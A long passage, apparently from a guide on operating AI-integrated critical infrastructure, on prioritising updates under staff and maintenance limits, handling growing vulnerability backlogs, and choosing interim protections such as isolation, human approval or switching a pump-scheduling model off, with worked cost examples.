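Tables and scores show which updates are urgent, but not which ones a team can finish. Updates require different amounts of staff time, computing power and outage time. Some can share a rebuild, while others need the same engineer, test machine or maintenance window. An operator who follows the order of urgency alone can therefore prevent less harm than one who also accounts for these constraints.

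### Harm avoided per week

To schedule updates, an operator can value each one by the expected harm avoided for each week it is finished earlier. Suppose a flaw creates a 2% chance each week of an attack that would cost $400,000, and the update removes 90% of that risk. Finishing a week earlier is then worth 0.02 × $400,000 × 0.9 = $7,200. For a safety fault, the operator can use the estimated number of harmful events per week instead of the chance of attack. The risk that the update itself breaks something arises mostly once, whenever it is installed, so it affects whether to install the update more than when.

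The operator then looks for the set of updates with the highest total value that fits within every limit. Mathematicians call this the *knapsack problem*, after a hiker who wants to fill a bag with the most valuable items it can hold:

*maximise v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ*

*subject to c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ C*

Each *x* is 1 if the operator does that update now and 0 if it waits. *v* is the update's value, *c* is the amount of a resource it uses and *C* is the amount available. Each scarce resource, such as engineer-hours, computing time or minutes of outage, has its own limit of this form. The problem can be hard to solve exactly for very long lists, but a spreadsheet's solver can handle a few dozen updates.

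### Six updates and 100 hours

Suppose a water company has 100 engineer-hours and six updates waiting. It has already expressed all harm in a common unit. The chatbot, forecaster and pump scheduler run on the same serving software, which needs a 30-hour rebuild before engineers can update any of them.

| Update | Harm avoided per week | Hours, without rebuild | Hours, with a rebuild of its own | Harm avoided per hour |
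|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: chatbot | 12 | 5 | 35 | 0.34 |
| B: forecaster | 4 | 5 | 35 | 0.11 |
| C: pump scheduler | 20 | 15 | 45 | 0.44 |
| D: maintenance agent | 9 | 20 | 20 | 0.45 |
| E: leak detector | 15 | 80 | 80 | 0.19 |
| F: alarm adviser | 18 | 40 | 40 | 0.45 |

The last two columns count the full rebuild separately for A, B and C. A planner who ranks by the last column starts with D and F, which take 60 hours. Adding C would bring the total to 105 hours, so the planner skips it and adds A instead, for a total of 95 hours. This plan avoids 9 + 18 + 12 = 39 units of harm a week.

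But the company needs only one rebuild, so A, B and C together take 30 + 5 + 5 + 15 = 55 hours, and F brings the total to 95. This plan avoids 12 + 4 + 20 + 18 = 54 units a week, 38% more than the other plan for the same number of hours. No other combination within 100 hours avoids more.

Most of the difference comes from the wrong hour estimates, not from the ranking method. Even with the rebuild counted three times, solving the problem exactly would have led the planner to A, C and D, which appear to take exactly 100 hours and avoid 41 units, 2 more than D, F and A. Correcting the hours gains another 13 units.

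*Knapsack on Graphs with Relaxed Neighborhood Constraints* (2025) describes this variant as the knapsack problem with setups: a planner who picks anything from a group pays the group's fixed cost once. For the water company, the limit becomes:

*30y + 5a + 5b + 15c + 20d + 80e + 40f ≤ 100*

Here *y* must be 1 if any of *a*, *b* and *c* is 1.

Now suppose the company has overestimated F, and it avoids only 9 units a week. A, B, C and F then avoid 45 units in 95 hours. A, B, C and D avoid the same amount in 75 hours, so the company should replace F with D. The three updates that share the rebuild stay in the plan either way. F's estimate can fall by almost half before the choice changes.

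The calculation also shows how much harm overtime could prevent. With 15 more hours, the company could do D as well as A, B, C and F, and avoid another 9 units of harm a week.

### One upgrade, many flaws

One update often removes several flaws, so a count of open CVEs can greatly overstate the work. *KEVGraph* (Omondi, 2026) looks for the fewest software upgrades that together remove every fixable flaw, and schedules fixes for known exploited flaws early. On data from 924 public JavaScript projects, 417 upgrades covered 937 vulnerabilities, compared with an average of 495 upgrades when they were chosen at random.

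Ranking by CVSS took 419, so Omondi's plan improved on that method almost entirely by changing the order of upgrades. The plan removed its first KEV flaw with the first upgrade, while ranking by CVSS did so with the 18th. However, only five of the flaws were in KEV.

The method would mislead an operator in two ways. It assumes every upgrade takes the same resources, but upgrading an office tool and upgrading a pump controller take very different amounts. It also counts a flaw as removed once one installed version of a package is upgraded, even if another project still runs a different vulnerable version. A company with the same flawed library in its chatbot and its pump scheduler should count that flaw once for each system.

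### Hours that cannot be swapped

The example treats all 100 hours as interchangeable, but some work can only be done by particular engineers. Suppose only one engineer can do the 15 hours on the pump scheduler and the 40 on the alarm adviser, and that engineer has 50 hours free. The best plan no longer fits, and the company's best remaining option is A, B, C and D, which avoid 45 units. Five more hours from that engineer would avoid another 9 units a week, but five more from anyone else would make no difference.

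*Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022), a study of the health sector, found that few staff could handle complex jobs such as upgrading old systems, so these jobs had to wait for one overloaded expert.

Borrowing people from other teams helps only if they have the right knowledge and time to spare. Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, estimated how much critical work software teams could handle if each reserved up to a quarter of its capacity for it. At Qt, which makes software tools, teams could handle 12.8% of this work alone and 98.1% when they could borrow from teams with overlapping staff. At the database project MariaDB, every team had potential helpers, but the helpers were just as busy, and the share stayed at 14.2%. Stucke inferred expertise from who had closed past issues, but these records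 don't show whether those people were free or authorised to help. In a power company, many people with the right expertise could lack that authorisation.

Every maintenance window needs some setup time, however many updates it includes. *The Bin Packing Problem with Setups* (2025) studies how to pack items into the fewest containers when each class of item also needs setup space in every container that holds any of it. For an operator, the containers are maintenance windows and the setup might be the handover to manual control. Suppose moving a group of pumps to manual control and back takes 60 minutes, and each of three controllers needs a 50-minute update. All three updates fit into one four-hour window, because 60 + 3 × 50 = 210 minutes. Doing them on three separate nights would take 330 minutes, because staff would repeat the handover each night. The health-sector study found that updates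 with several restarts overran the usual four-hour windows, and teams had to arrange extra ones.

Some updates should never be scheduled in the same maintenance window. *Resilient Scheduling of Control Software Updates in Radial Power Distribution Systems* (2023) presents a method for scheduling updates to devices such as smart inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. The schedule must keep the grid safe even if the updates under way fail in the worst possible way. The method found a schedule for a network with 10,476 connection points in under three seconds, so computing the schedule should not be an obstacle.

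Computing power can also run short when retraining and deploying a model takes longer than the planned interval between retrains. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, simulated models with a limited number of retrains. In one setting, a model could retrain 20 times, once every 500 steps, but each new version took 520 steps to train and deploy. Each retrain was still running when the next one fell due, so the model could use only about half of its allowance. An operator should therefore plan around the number of retrains its pipeline can finish in a month, even if its budget allows more. Dasari used small linear models on made-up data, network traffic data and loan data, after wind-farm and pump data failed suitability checks. The accuracy results may not carry over to infrastructure, but the lost retrains do, because they depend only on the retraining schedule and how long each retrain takes.

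### The order of work

Once the water company has chosen A, B, C and F, it has to decide which to do first. If each job's weekly harm stays constant until the job is done, the company should start with the job that has the highest weekly harm per hour of work. This follows from comparing two jobs with weekly harms *w₁* and *w₂* that take *p₁* and *p₂* hours. Doing job 1 first delays job 2 by *p₁* hours, which adds harm proportional to *w₂p₁*. Doing job 2 first adds harm proportional to *w₁p₂*. Job 1 should therefore go first if *w₁p₂* > *w₂p₁*, or equivalently if *w₁/p₁* > *w₂/p₂*.

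The shared rebuild avoids no harm by itself, so the company should compare the whole group with F. Including the rebuild, A, B and C avoid 36 units of harm in 55 hours, or 0.65 an hour, compared with 0.45 for F, so the group goes first. Within the group, the rebuild comes first, followed by A (12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 units an hour), C (1.3) and B (0.8).

If the team works 25 hours a week, the total harm while these four updates wait is:

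| Order | A | C | B | F | Total harm while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group first | Week 1.4 | Week 2.0 | Week 2.2 | Week 3.8 | 134 |
| F first | Week 3.0 | Week 3.6 | Week 3.8 | Week 1.6 | 152 |

Each total is the sum of weekly harm multiplied by weeks of waiting. For the first row, that is 12 × 1.4 + 20 × 2.0 + 4 × 2.2 + 18 × 3.8 = 134.

The rule fails when the harm from delay varies from week to week. Delaying an update to a demand model may do little harm in April but a great deal in July, just before a heatwave. For jobs with fixed deadlines, a simple alternative is to do the one with the earliest deadline first. If every job is ready to start and there is some order in which one team can meet all the deadlines, the team can also meet them in this order.

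Work that takes weeks but few staff hours, such as collecting data for the voltage model, should start at once even if the update ranks low. The same applies to long test periods. Validating ordinary software packages commonly takes two to six weeks, and longer for embedded or regulated components, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026).

### When updates arrive faster than staff finish them

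After its first 100 hours, the water company has D and E left, which together take exactly 100 hours, so it could finish everything in two rounds if no new updates arrived. But new updates do arrive, and they could delay the leak detector's update in every round because updating it avoids only 0.19 units per hour. A company can prevent this by setting a maximum wait or by reserving some hours for large jobs.

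If 12 updates arrive each week and staff finish 10, the backlog grows by two a week and reaches 104 after a year. A new update at the back of the queue then waits more than ten weeks. If three of the 12 are urgent, doing those first almost eliminates their wait, but staff can then finish only seven other updates a week while nine arrive. The backlog still grows by two a week, however staff rank the updates.

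Records from Qualys show something close to this for KEV flaws. Abbasi reports that the number of instances, each one a flaw on a particular machine, rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over four years. Organisations closed more instances in 2025 than in any earlier year, and the share still open after 28 days fell from about 45% to 35% over the four years. But because the total number of instances grew nearly eightfold, the number still open after 28 days rose from 31 million to 184 million. Some of the growth in the total could come from Qualys scanning more machines.

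Many updates have not reached operators yet. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found about 25 verified flaws a day in open-source software over nine weeks, while developers made about 1.5 credited repairs a day. Help Net Security takes these figures from Tuskira, a security company, which considers the repair count a minimum because some developers release fixes quietly. A shorter queue of updates today may therefore only mean that developers have not finished the fixes.

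Stucke examined the issue trackers of the Apache and Mozilla software projects, which contain ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. At least 94% of new issues joined queues where issues arrived at least as fast as developers resolved them. Issues in those queues took about three times as long to resolve as those in shrinking queues. When Stucke replayed the records with the most severe issues handled first, critical ones stayed open an estimated 227 fewer days at Apache and 59 fewer at Mozilla, with no extra staff. This estimate assumes that developers can swap one job for another within a team.

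Reserving staff for critical work could also help, but only if the reserve is large enough. Stucke modelled this for Apache, where critical issues actually took 265 days on average:

| Capacity reserved for critical work | How busy the reserve is | Estimated average time |
|---|---|---|
| 19.7% | 90% | 640 days |
| 25.4% | 70% | 137.5 days |
| 35.5% | 50% | 46.7 days |

The smallest reserve does worse than no reserve. When staff are busy 90% of the time, a few long jobs or several jobs arriving together can create a queue that takes a long time to clear. The median critical issue at Apache took only 17 days, so the reserve mainly shortens the rare cases that take years. Nobody has tried such a reserve in practice, and the hours it uses are unavailable for other work.

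SC Media's *AI ‘solved’ the wrong half of the vulnerability management lifecycle*, an opinion column, argues that teams fall behind because they can't establish quickly enough which findings are real, reachable and theirs to fix, and that patching capacity was never the problem. The health-sector study partly supports this, since scanning, assessment, prioritisation and testing accounted for the longest delays there. But checking a finding also takes hours, often from the engineers who install the updates. An operator can put these checks in the same queue as the updates and estimate the hours each will take, since half an hour spent showing that a flaw is unreachable may save 20 hours of patching.

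An operator has to measure its capacity to know whether it is falling behind. Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, estimated how many people were working on a queue, and how much they finished, from the dates when flaws were found and fixed. They report 91–96% accuracy on open-source data and a logistics company's tickets. They also found that capacity shifted from one period to the next, so last year's average may be a poor guide to next month. An operator can start more simply by plotting arrivals and completions each week and checking whether the gap is widening.

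### A model of discovery outpacing repair

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, modelled how such a backlog might affect an organisation with connected systems. The results come from simulations, not from real networks or attacks. The model works as follows:

1. Each system contains undiscovered flaws, and new code keeps adding more. AI multiplies the speed of discovery by *k*.
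2. Discoveries that need action join a backlog, from which staff can remove only a limited number at each step.
3. When discoveries exceed the capacity to assess them, ranking gets worse and dangerous flaws wait longer.
4. The backlog makes a system easier to compromise, and an attacker can spread from it to connected systems.

In the short run, the backlog stays stable only if *k*, the factor by which AI speeds up the discovery of flaws, is below the repair capacity divided by the normal discovery rate. If staff can fix 10 flaws a week and would normally learn of four, the backlog grows if AI makes discovery more than 2.5 times as fast.

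AI may find years of accumulated flaws in a few months, but in the long run it can't find flaws faster than developers introduce them. An operator may therefore need temporary staff for the initial surge and a smaller permanent increase afterwards. The model can't predict how long the surge will last.

Faghani simulated 260 systems over 70 time steps, with discovery running at *k* times its normal speed, for values of *k* up to 10. Backlogs and compromises both grew with *k*. Faghani then compared three defences at *k* = 8, in a network where a few systems have many connections. Segmentation meant weakening the connections between systems by 60%, and risk was the compromised share of the network, weighted by each system's importance.

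| Defence | Backlog | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Double the repair capacity | 0.330 | 0.657 |
| Segmentation | 0.883 | 0.828 |
| Both | 0.343 | 0.623 |

In the paper's figures, doubling the repair capacity left much less risk than segmentation did, and combining the two was only slightly better than doubling repair capacity alone. These results contradict the abstract's claim that segmentation can limit the spread of compromise more effectively than faster repair in such networks.

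Even that result deserves little weight, because attackers in all three cases held a fifth of the network, weighted by importance, within two and a half of the 70 steps. The simulation therefore compares defences in a network that is already largely compromised, and they might rank differently under a milder attack. The model also counts danger only from known flaws, so finding a flaw before an attacker does has no benefit in the model, and faster discovery will always look dangerous. The condition for a stable backlog doesn't depend on either assumption, and operators can use it with their own figures.

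### Estimates that may be wrong

The water company's plan leaves five hours spare. If the rebuild takes 36 hours instead of 30, the four updates no longer fit, and the company has to drop the forecaster, its least valuable update. Such overruns are likely, since in Stucke's Apache data the average time to resolve an issue was 10.7 times the median because a few issues took extremely long. A plan that assumes typical times will often fail, so planners should specify in advance which update to drop.

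F comes last, after 55 hours of other work, so engineers can also use the spare hours to check its estimated value before they commit 40 hours to it.

Two updates with the same average value can differ in risk. Suppose D certainly avoids 9 units, while F has equal chances of avoiding 18 or nothing. Combined with A, B and C, D always brings the total avoided to 45 units, while F brings it to 54 half of the time and 36 the other half. A company that must avoid at least 45 units should choose D, but if it must avoid at least 50, only F gives it a chance. *Knapsack on Graphs with Relaxed Neighborhood Constraints* mentions earlier work on this problem of maximising the probability of reaching a target when returns are uncertain.

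### Limits that override the sum

A plan that maximises total value can leave one person in serious danger because many smaller benefits outweigh the risk. Safety regulators don't accept this. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, refers to three regions of risk, one of them unacceptable. An operator can apply the same principle by requiring every update that addresses an unacceptable risk, whatever the update's value per hour.

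Suppose the leak detector watches for chlorine gas at a treatment works, and its fault puts workers at a risk above the company's limit. The company must then spend 80 hours on E. Only D fits in the remaining 20, and the plan avoids 24 units of harm a week instead of 54. The company should therefore look for a way to meet the limit in fewer hours. If engineers could bring the risk below the limit by installing portable gas alarms in five hours, the company could do that along with A, B, C and F in exactly 100 hours, with E still in the queue.

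Even for risks below the unacceptable region, British law doesn't weigh cost and risk equally. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes a 1949 court ruling that an employer may leave a risk in place only if the sacrifice needed to avert it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The sacrifice includes money and time, so a limit of 100 hours doesn't by itself justify leaving a risk in place, and the company may have to hire a contractor for the other 80.

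### When to rank again

CISA advises organisations to reassess even the least urgent vulnerabilities when new information appears. For AI-integrated systems, that should include news about the plant and the model as well as the flaw. The following events would justify a new ranking:

- Attackers start using the flaw, or someone publishes a working exploit.
- The system becomes reachable from a new network, or gains a new permission.
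- The fallback or an interim protection fails.
- Measured errors exceed the rate assumed in the estimate of harm.
- A test fails, a supplier withdraws a patch, or a key engineer becomes unavailable.
- Demand or weather changes how much harm an outage would do.

Overly sensitive triggers waste capacity. In Dasari's simulations, models that retrained whenever their error rate crossed a threshold used up much of their retraining allowance on random variation before conditions had changed. Retraining on a fixed schedule worked better under sudden and gradual change, at least for models that didn't learn between retrains. A sensible arrangement is to rank all systems once a week and re-rank immediately only for a short list of serious events.

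A new ranking should use the hours of work that remain, not the original estimate. Suppose the team has done 20 of F's 40 hours when D's value rises from 9 to 16 units a week. Finishing F takes 20 more hours and avoids 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9 for each hour of work, while D avoids 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8, so the team should finish F first. Using F's original 40 hours would give it only 0.45 and wrongly put D ahead.

### Who decides

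Security staff tend to want a patch installed quickly. Safety engineers worry about changing a system they have already validated, and the model's owner worries that the patch will make the model less accurate. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* says that internal groups would typically meet to agree on a response to the most urgent vulnerabilities, but it doesn't specify whose view prevails if they disagree.

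The groups often disagree about only one number, and they can check whether the difference would change the decision. For example, the earlier patch for a pumping station removes 90% of the flaw's expected cost but could stop the pumps, which would cost $500,000. If attackers are using the flaw and its expected cost is $80,000, the patch saves an expected $72,000. Installing it is better than leaving the flaw in place unless the chance of stopping the pumps is above 14.4% (72,000 ÷ 500,000). If the security team estimates that chance at 2% and the safety engineer estimates it at 10%, they don't need to settle the disagreement, because both estimates support installing the patch.

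For the remaining cases, an operator could divide the decision among its staff. Security staff estimate the likelihood of an attack, safety engineers estimate the harm it would cause, and the model's owner estimates the hours the update would take and the likely loss of accuracy. A named operations manager responsible for the whole service then decides by a fixed deadline. Safety engineers can block a change that would take the plant outside its validated limits, but they must then agree with the security team on how to protect the system in the meantime.

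Delaying an update is often the safer choice for the person who must approve it. Federal News Network's *Federal vulnerability management is stuck. A patch wave is coming anyway* (2026) argues that approving officials hesitate partly because a bad patch could damage their careers. If a patch stops the pumps, the official who approved it is easy to identify, whereas an attack through an unpatched flaw may look like nobody's fault. An operator can correct this imbalance by also requiring a signature to postpone an update, with the expected harm from each week of delay written beside it.

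## Protecting the systems that must wait

An operator that postpones an update must also decide how to protect the system in the meantime. An *interim protection*, which security texts call a *compensating control*, lowers the risk from a flaw without removing the flaw. Some of these measures have almost no drawbacks, while others take away the function the operator bought the AI for.

### Eight measures and what they cost

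The table lists the measures roughly in order of how much function the system loses, from least to most. The order and the times are planning estimates.

| Measure | Helps against | Time to apply | How to check it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove internet access | Attacks from outside | Minutes for one known connection, weeks for a whole company | Scan from outside and search the site for modems | A connection that nobody listed stays open |
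| Separate networks | Spread from office or supplier networks | Days to months | Test which machines can still connect | Exceptions pile up |
| Block known attack inputs | Attacks that someone has already described | Hours | Replay recorded attacks and normal requests | New attacks don't match the rule |
| Narrow the AI's permissions | Harmful actions in other software | Minutes to hours | Try a forbidden action | Someone restores the permission to get a job done |
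| Require human approval | Wrong or manipulated actions that leave time for a check | Hours to days | Include wrong proposals in an exercise | Staff approve without looking |
| Restore an earlier model | Faults that came with the latest version or its data | Minutes to days | Regression tests | Older faults return |
| Switch to manual or rule-based operation | Any fault in the model | Minutes to hours, if staff have practised | Run a full shift without the model | Too few trained people |
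| Shut the AI down | Any flaw in the AI-integrated system | Minutes, once someone decides | Confirm that nothing still relies on it | Another system needed its output |

Operators can remove internet access with little disruption because few controllers need a public address. Engineers who work remotely can connect through a virtual private network or a secure gateway, as CISA told water utilities in July, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*. NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* advises opening a connection only while someone needs it. Some AI products, however, need the internet to work at all, so disconnecting them amounts to switching the model off. In their December 2025 guidance on AI in OT, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, advise operators to ask vendors whether a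 product can run on site without a constant connection.

Separating networks limits how far an intruder can get from one machine. In the NCSC's example, a sensor is allowed to communicate with its own controller but with nothing else in the same zone. Separation this fine takes longer to set up because engineers first have to find out which connections the plant relies on. The NCSC also warns against using obsolete products to enforce the separation, so a firewall that no longer gets updates is unsuitable.

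*Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* (Lee, 2026) recommends protecting equipment that nobody can patch with a combination of separate networks, close monitoring and devices that block attack traffic. Lee works for Cisco, which sells such devices. According to TechTarget's *Vulnerability management needs an update for the AI era*, attackers with AI tools can produce new variations faster than defenders can write rules that match known attacks. The NCSC prefers rules that describe what is allowed and reject everything else. For example, the illustrative pump model could accept only tank levels between empty and full. Such a rule would also catch a broken sensor that reports an impossible level, but not one that reports a plausible wrong level.

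Narrowing permissions works well for AI agents, which often have more access than their tasks require. CISA and its partners advise against giving agents broad access to critical systems, so an operator that has followed this advice will have little access to withdraw.

Human approval is harder to arrange for a model that acts often. The pump model chooses 2,016 settings a week, far more than anyone can review with care. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest having a person step in at certain points, for instance when a value crosses a safety threshold or an independent sensor gives a different reading. The company could also have someone approve a schedule once an hour.

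Restoring an earlier model does not fix a flaw in the serving software, and it can worsen drift because the earlier model learned from even older data. It also requires a saved copy that the company knows is sound. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, writing in POWER, recommends routinely saving known-safe states.

The last two measures differ in whether another system takes over. A water company that switches to its older pump controls still has automatic pumping, but a bank that shuts down its fraud model may have no other way to screen payments as they arrive.

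### The case for cutting exposure first

Industrial security consultant Patrick Miller argues in a December 2026 article for Ampyx Cyber that owners of control systems should work on exposure first. Miller starts from a 30 November CISA alert about *agentic offensive frameworks*, programs that use language models to carry out attacks. CISA said these programs make attacks faster and more numerous but do not change the methods or vulnerabilities that attackers use. Patching faster, the usual response, has never been possible for control systems. The question about exposure is also the only one of the four in BOD 26-04 whose answer an owner can change. Miller therefore wants owners to put their control systems behind one managed entry point and manage that entry point as if it were the whole job.

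Miller cites Microsoft's report that a group using one of these programs, ARTEX, tried to sign in to accounts at more than 2,250 organisations, making 2,900 attempts a minute. In several cases the group had privileged access to cloud systems less than three hours after first contact. No operator could test and install a patch on a pump controller in that time. Miller also cites Britain's NCSC, which found in November that the programs give a typical attacker no new capability and mostly exploit long-neglected weaknesses, such as missing logins and passwords left in public code.

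Most of the evidence on speed comes from office and cloud accounts. The July attacks on US water systems are a closer match for systems that run pumps and valves. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026) reports that CISA counted more than 100 exposed water systems targeted that month. The intruders changed passwords on controllers to lock operators out, and changed network addresses to disconnect the controllers. Faster patching might not have prevented this, because controllers of a kind common at the affected sites have a flaw for which the manufacturer has no patch, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran-Linked Hackers Hit 36 Minnesota Water Systems*. Taking the controllers off the internet would have closed the attackers' route in.

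Reducing exposure can also be slow. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos says in SC Media's *Unspecified threat actors targeting US water systems, CISA warns* that finding every exposed device, rebuilding remote access and checking every controller can take days or weeks, while the Minnesota attacks suggest that defenders may have only hours. As Miller says, owners control this timeline, but only if they start before an attack.

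Finding the devices often takes the longest. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports that about 70% of the roughly 134,000 exposed industrial control hosts Censys sees are on consumer and mobile networks. Their addresses are often registered to the telecom company, so researchers who find a device may be unable to warn its owner. CISA has warned utilities about mobile modems that suppliers or staff installed without documenting them. A scan of the company's own addresses would miss these modems, but the company could look for them by asking its suppliers and checking its phone bills for SIM cards that nobody can account for.

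### What remains open after disconnection

A controller without a public address can still be reachable from an office computer. A report by Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory found that more than 70% of attacks on OT began in office IT systems, according to Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026). The report also found that intruders spent an average of 185 days in the early stages of an attack. That gave defenders months to notice, but the report's set of public incidents ends in 2022, and intruders who gain privileged access in three hours leave defenders much less time.

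Attackers can also get in through suppliers. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports the FBI's assessment that ARTEX is particularly effective against neglected systems such as supplier portals, and that it can map which organisations trust each other and enter through the weaker one. The NCSC warns that on an undivided network, a contractor who connects to maintain one device may be able to reach all the others. Separate networks and short-lived access reduce this risk and limit what a dishonest employee can do. To guard against insiders, the NCSC also advises that no single person or system should control every part of a critical function.

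Cutting exposure doesn't help with faults that occur without an attack. The electricity company's voltage model will drift just as fast on an isolated server. Isolation can even make drift worse if it cuts off the weather data the model uses or the vendor's engineers who would have noticed the errors.

Some connections also exist for good reasons, such as remote monitoring of unstaffed sites. In *Let's Talk About Why all This OT Stuff is Connected* (2026), Carhart, who responds to attacks on these systems, describes frustration with office-security specialists who ask why owners can't just disconnect them. Benjamin Bachmann, head of information security at the industrial services company Bilfinger, doubts that full disconnection exists in practice. In Help Net Security's *The air gap is a myth and other OT security truths* (2026), Bachmann says a supposedly disconnected system typically turns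 out to have a forgotten mobile-network adapter in a cabinet.

CISA's alert is broader than Miller's argument because it asks organisations to improve detection and practise their response as well as to reduce exposure, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Detection should work fairly well for now, because the new attack programs are easy to notice. In one case that Miller cites, an attacker's agent tested 27 permissions in 23 seconds, which no employee would do. Miller's order of work still seems right for an operator with an exposed controller. Once that controller is behind a gateway, the operator would probably gain more from working on monitoring or the office network than from further work on the gateway.

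### Deciding to switch the model off

Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), says that an alert can arrive in seconds but the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. Better alarms can't remove that delay. The operator can shorten it only by making most of the decision in advance.

At Bilfinger, security staff and plant engineers agree beforehand which part of a network to isolate, under which conditions and at what cost per hour, and then practise isolating it. Bachmann argues for keeping that cost low because, if the plan requires halting production, an attacker can stop the plant just by triggering the plan. A working fallback for the model avoids this problem.

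CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to set thresholds at which a system returns to conventional control, such as when the model's outputs fall below a safety limit. They also want the plant's safety and incident procedures to include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI. If the AI is part of a vendor's product, the contract should let the operator turn off the AI features, because otherwise only the vendor might be able to disable the model.

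For the pump model, a written rule might be:

- Switch to the older automation if two settings in an hour fall outside the approved range, or if tank level and an independent gauge disagree for 15 minutes.
- The shift supervisor may do this without asking anyone.
- Only the operations manager may switch the model back on, after engineers have found the cause.

The levels of authority deliberately differ because a needless switch to the older automation wastes some electricity, while a needless delay could burst a main.

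The supervisor also needs to know what else uses the model's output, because staff who don't know what depends on a system can't predict what will stop when they turn it off. In a Honeywell survey of 603 security, risk and operations leaders in critical infrastructure, only 21% reported a complete inventory of connected equipment, according to Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall* (2026). Among those who had been through a significant incident, 42% of organisations with good inventories recovered within six hours, compared with 25% of the rest. However, the second group had only 91 respondents, and companies with good inventories may be better run in general.

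### Whether people can still run the service

In the July attacks, more than 30 water systems in Minnesota lost some of their automatic controls or communications, and most kept running manually, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. Plymouth's staff disconnected the affected equipment and ran it manually. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the well and treatment plant stopped, and IBTimes UK reports that staff needed roughly 90 minutes to bring the plant back under manual control. Maple Plain declared a local emergency to free up resources.

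This is encouraging, but it doesn't show much about how utilities would manage during a long wait for an update. Plymouth was back to normal within days, and the accounts don't give the number of extra staff or their overtime. These utilities had also lost ordinary automation, and their staff presumably knew the manual procedures for it. A team that has left pump schedules to a model for five years may have forgotten how to write one. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that regular human involvement in decisions keeps people trained, which is a reason to require staff to approve some decisions even when the model works well.

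Finding enough staff can be harder than finding staff with the right skills. Keeping one extra person at a control desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week. That is 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or at least five once the company allows for holidays and sickness. Many small utilities could find five people for a weekend but not for ten weeks over a summer.

Through its CI Fortify programme, CISA asks operators to prepare for isolated operation "for weeks to months" and to practise switching to manual control, Cybersecurity Dive reports. An operator can test itself by running a full day shift and a full night shift without the model and recording the errors and the hours. Staff should take some readings directly from gauges during the exercise. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) notes that intruders in related attacks altered the data on operators' screens,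 so staff who can work only from the screen may have no true manual fallback.

### A pump scheduler that must wait ten weeks

Suppose the water company's pump scheduler has a flaw in its serving software and has also drifted. A new version would fix both problems but needs ten weeks of testing. The figures here are invented.

Without protection, there is a 2% chance each week of an attack that would cost $500,000, or $10,000 a week on average. The drift bursts a main once every ten weeks, at $40,000 each time, or $4,000 a week. The company's options are:

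- *Isolate it.* This removes 80% of the attack risk and none of the drift. The model loses its weather data, and the supplier's engineers have to visit the site.
- *Make it advisory.* Staff spend 20 minutes of every hour reviewing its schedule. They prevent 70% of the harm from an attack and 75% of the harm from drift, but slower adjustments waste electricity.
- *Switch it off and use the older automation.* The scheduler's flaws no longer matter, but the older rules waste more electricity and burst a main about every 33 weeks.
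- *Switch it off and run the pumps by hand.* The results are the same as with the older automation, but someone has to be at the desk day and night.

With staff time at $50 an hour, the weekly costs are:

| Option | Attack | Burst mains | Lost function | Staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | $10,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $0 | $14,000 |
| Isolate it | $2,000 | $4,000 | $500 | $500 | $7,000 |
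| Make it advisory | $3,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,800 | $7,800 |
| Off, older automation | $0 | $1,200 | $3,000 | $500 | $4,700 |
| Off, by hand | $0 | $1,200 | $3,000 | $8,400 | $12,600 |

Switching the scheduler off is the best choice if the older automation works and almost the worst if it doesn't, so the company should test the older automation before it compares the options.

The company can also combine measures. If isolating the scheduler and making it advisory work independently, the attack cost falls to $10,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 = $600, and the total falls to $600 + $1,000 + $1,500 + $3,300 = $6,400 a week. This is lower than with either measure alone but still higher than with the older automation.

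Hot weather could reverse that result. Mondaq reports an FBI warning that a loss of pressure may let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. Suppose the older automation has a 2% chance of losing pressure in each hot week, at a cost of $200,000. Its weekly cost then rises from $4,700 to $8,700 in hot weeks, and the isolated, advisory scheduler becomes the better choice at $6,400. If the last four of the ten weeks are hot, the company does best to use the older automation for six weeks and then switch to the isolated scheduler. That plan costs 6 × $4,700 + 4 × $6,400 = $53,800, compared with $63,000 for using the older automation throughout and $140,000 for leaving the scheduler as it is.

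The attack and drift figures are the least certain, so the company should check how wrong they would have to be to change the decision to switch the scheduler off. In cool weather, the older automation costs $4,700 regardless of the chance of attack. Leaving the scheduler alone would be cheaper only if attacks and drift together cost less than $4,700, which is a third of the estimate.

### How an interim measure changes the ranking

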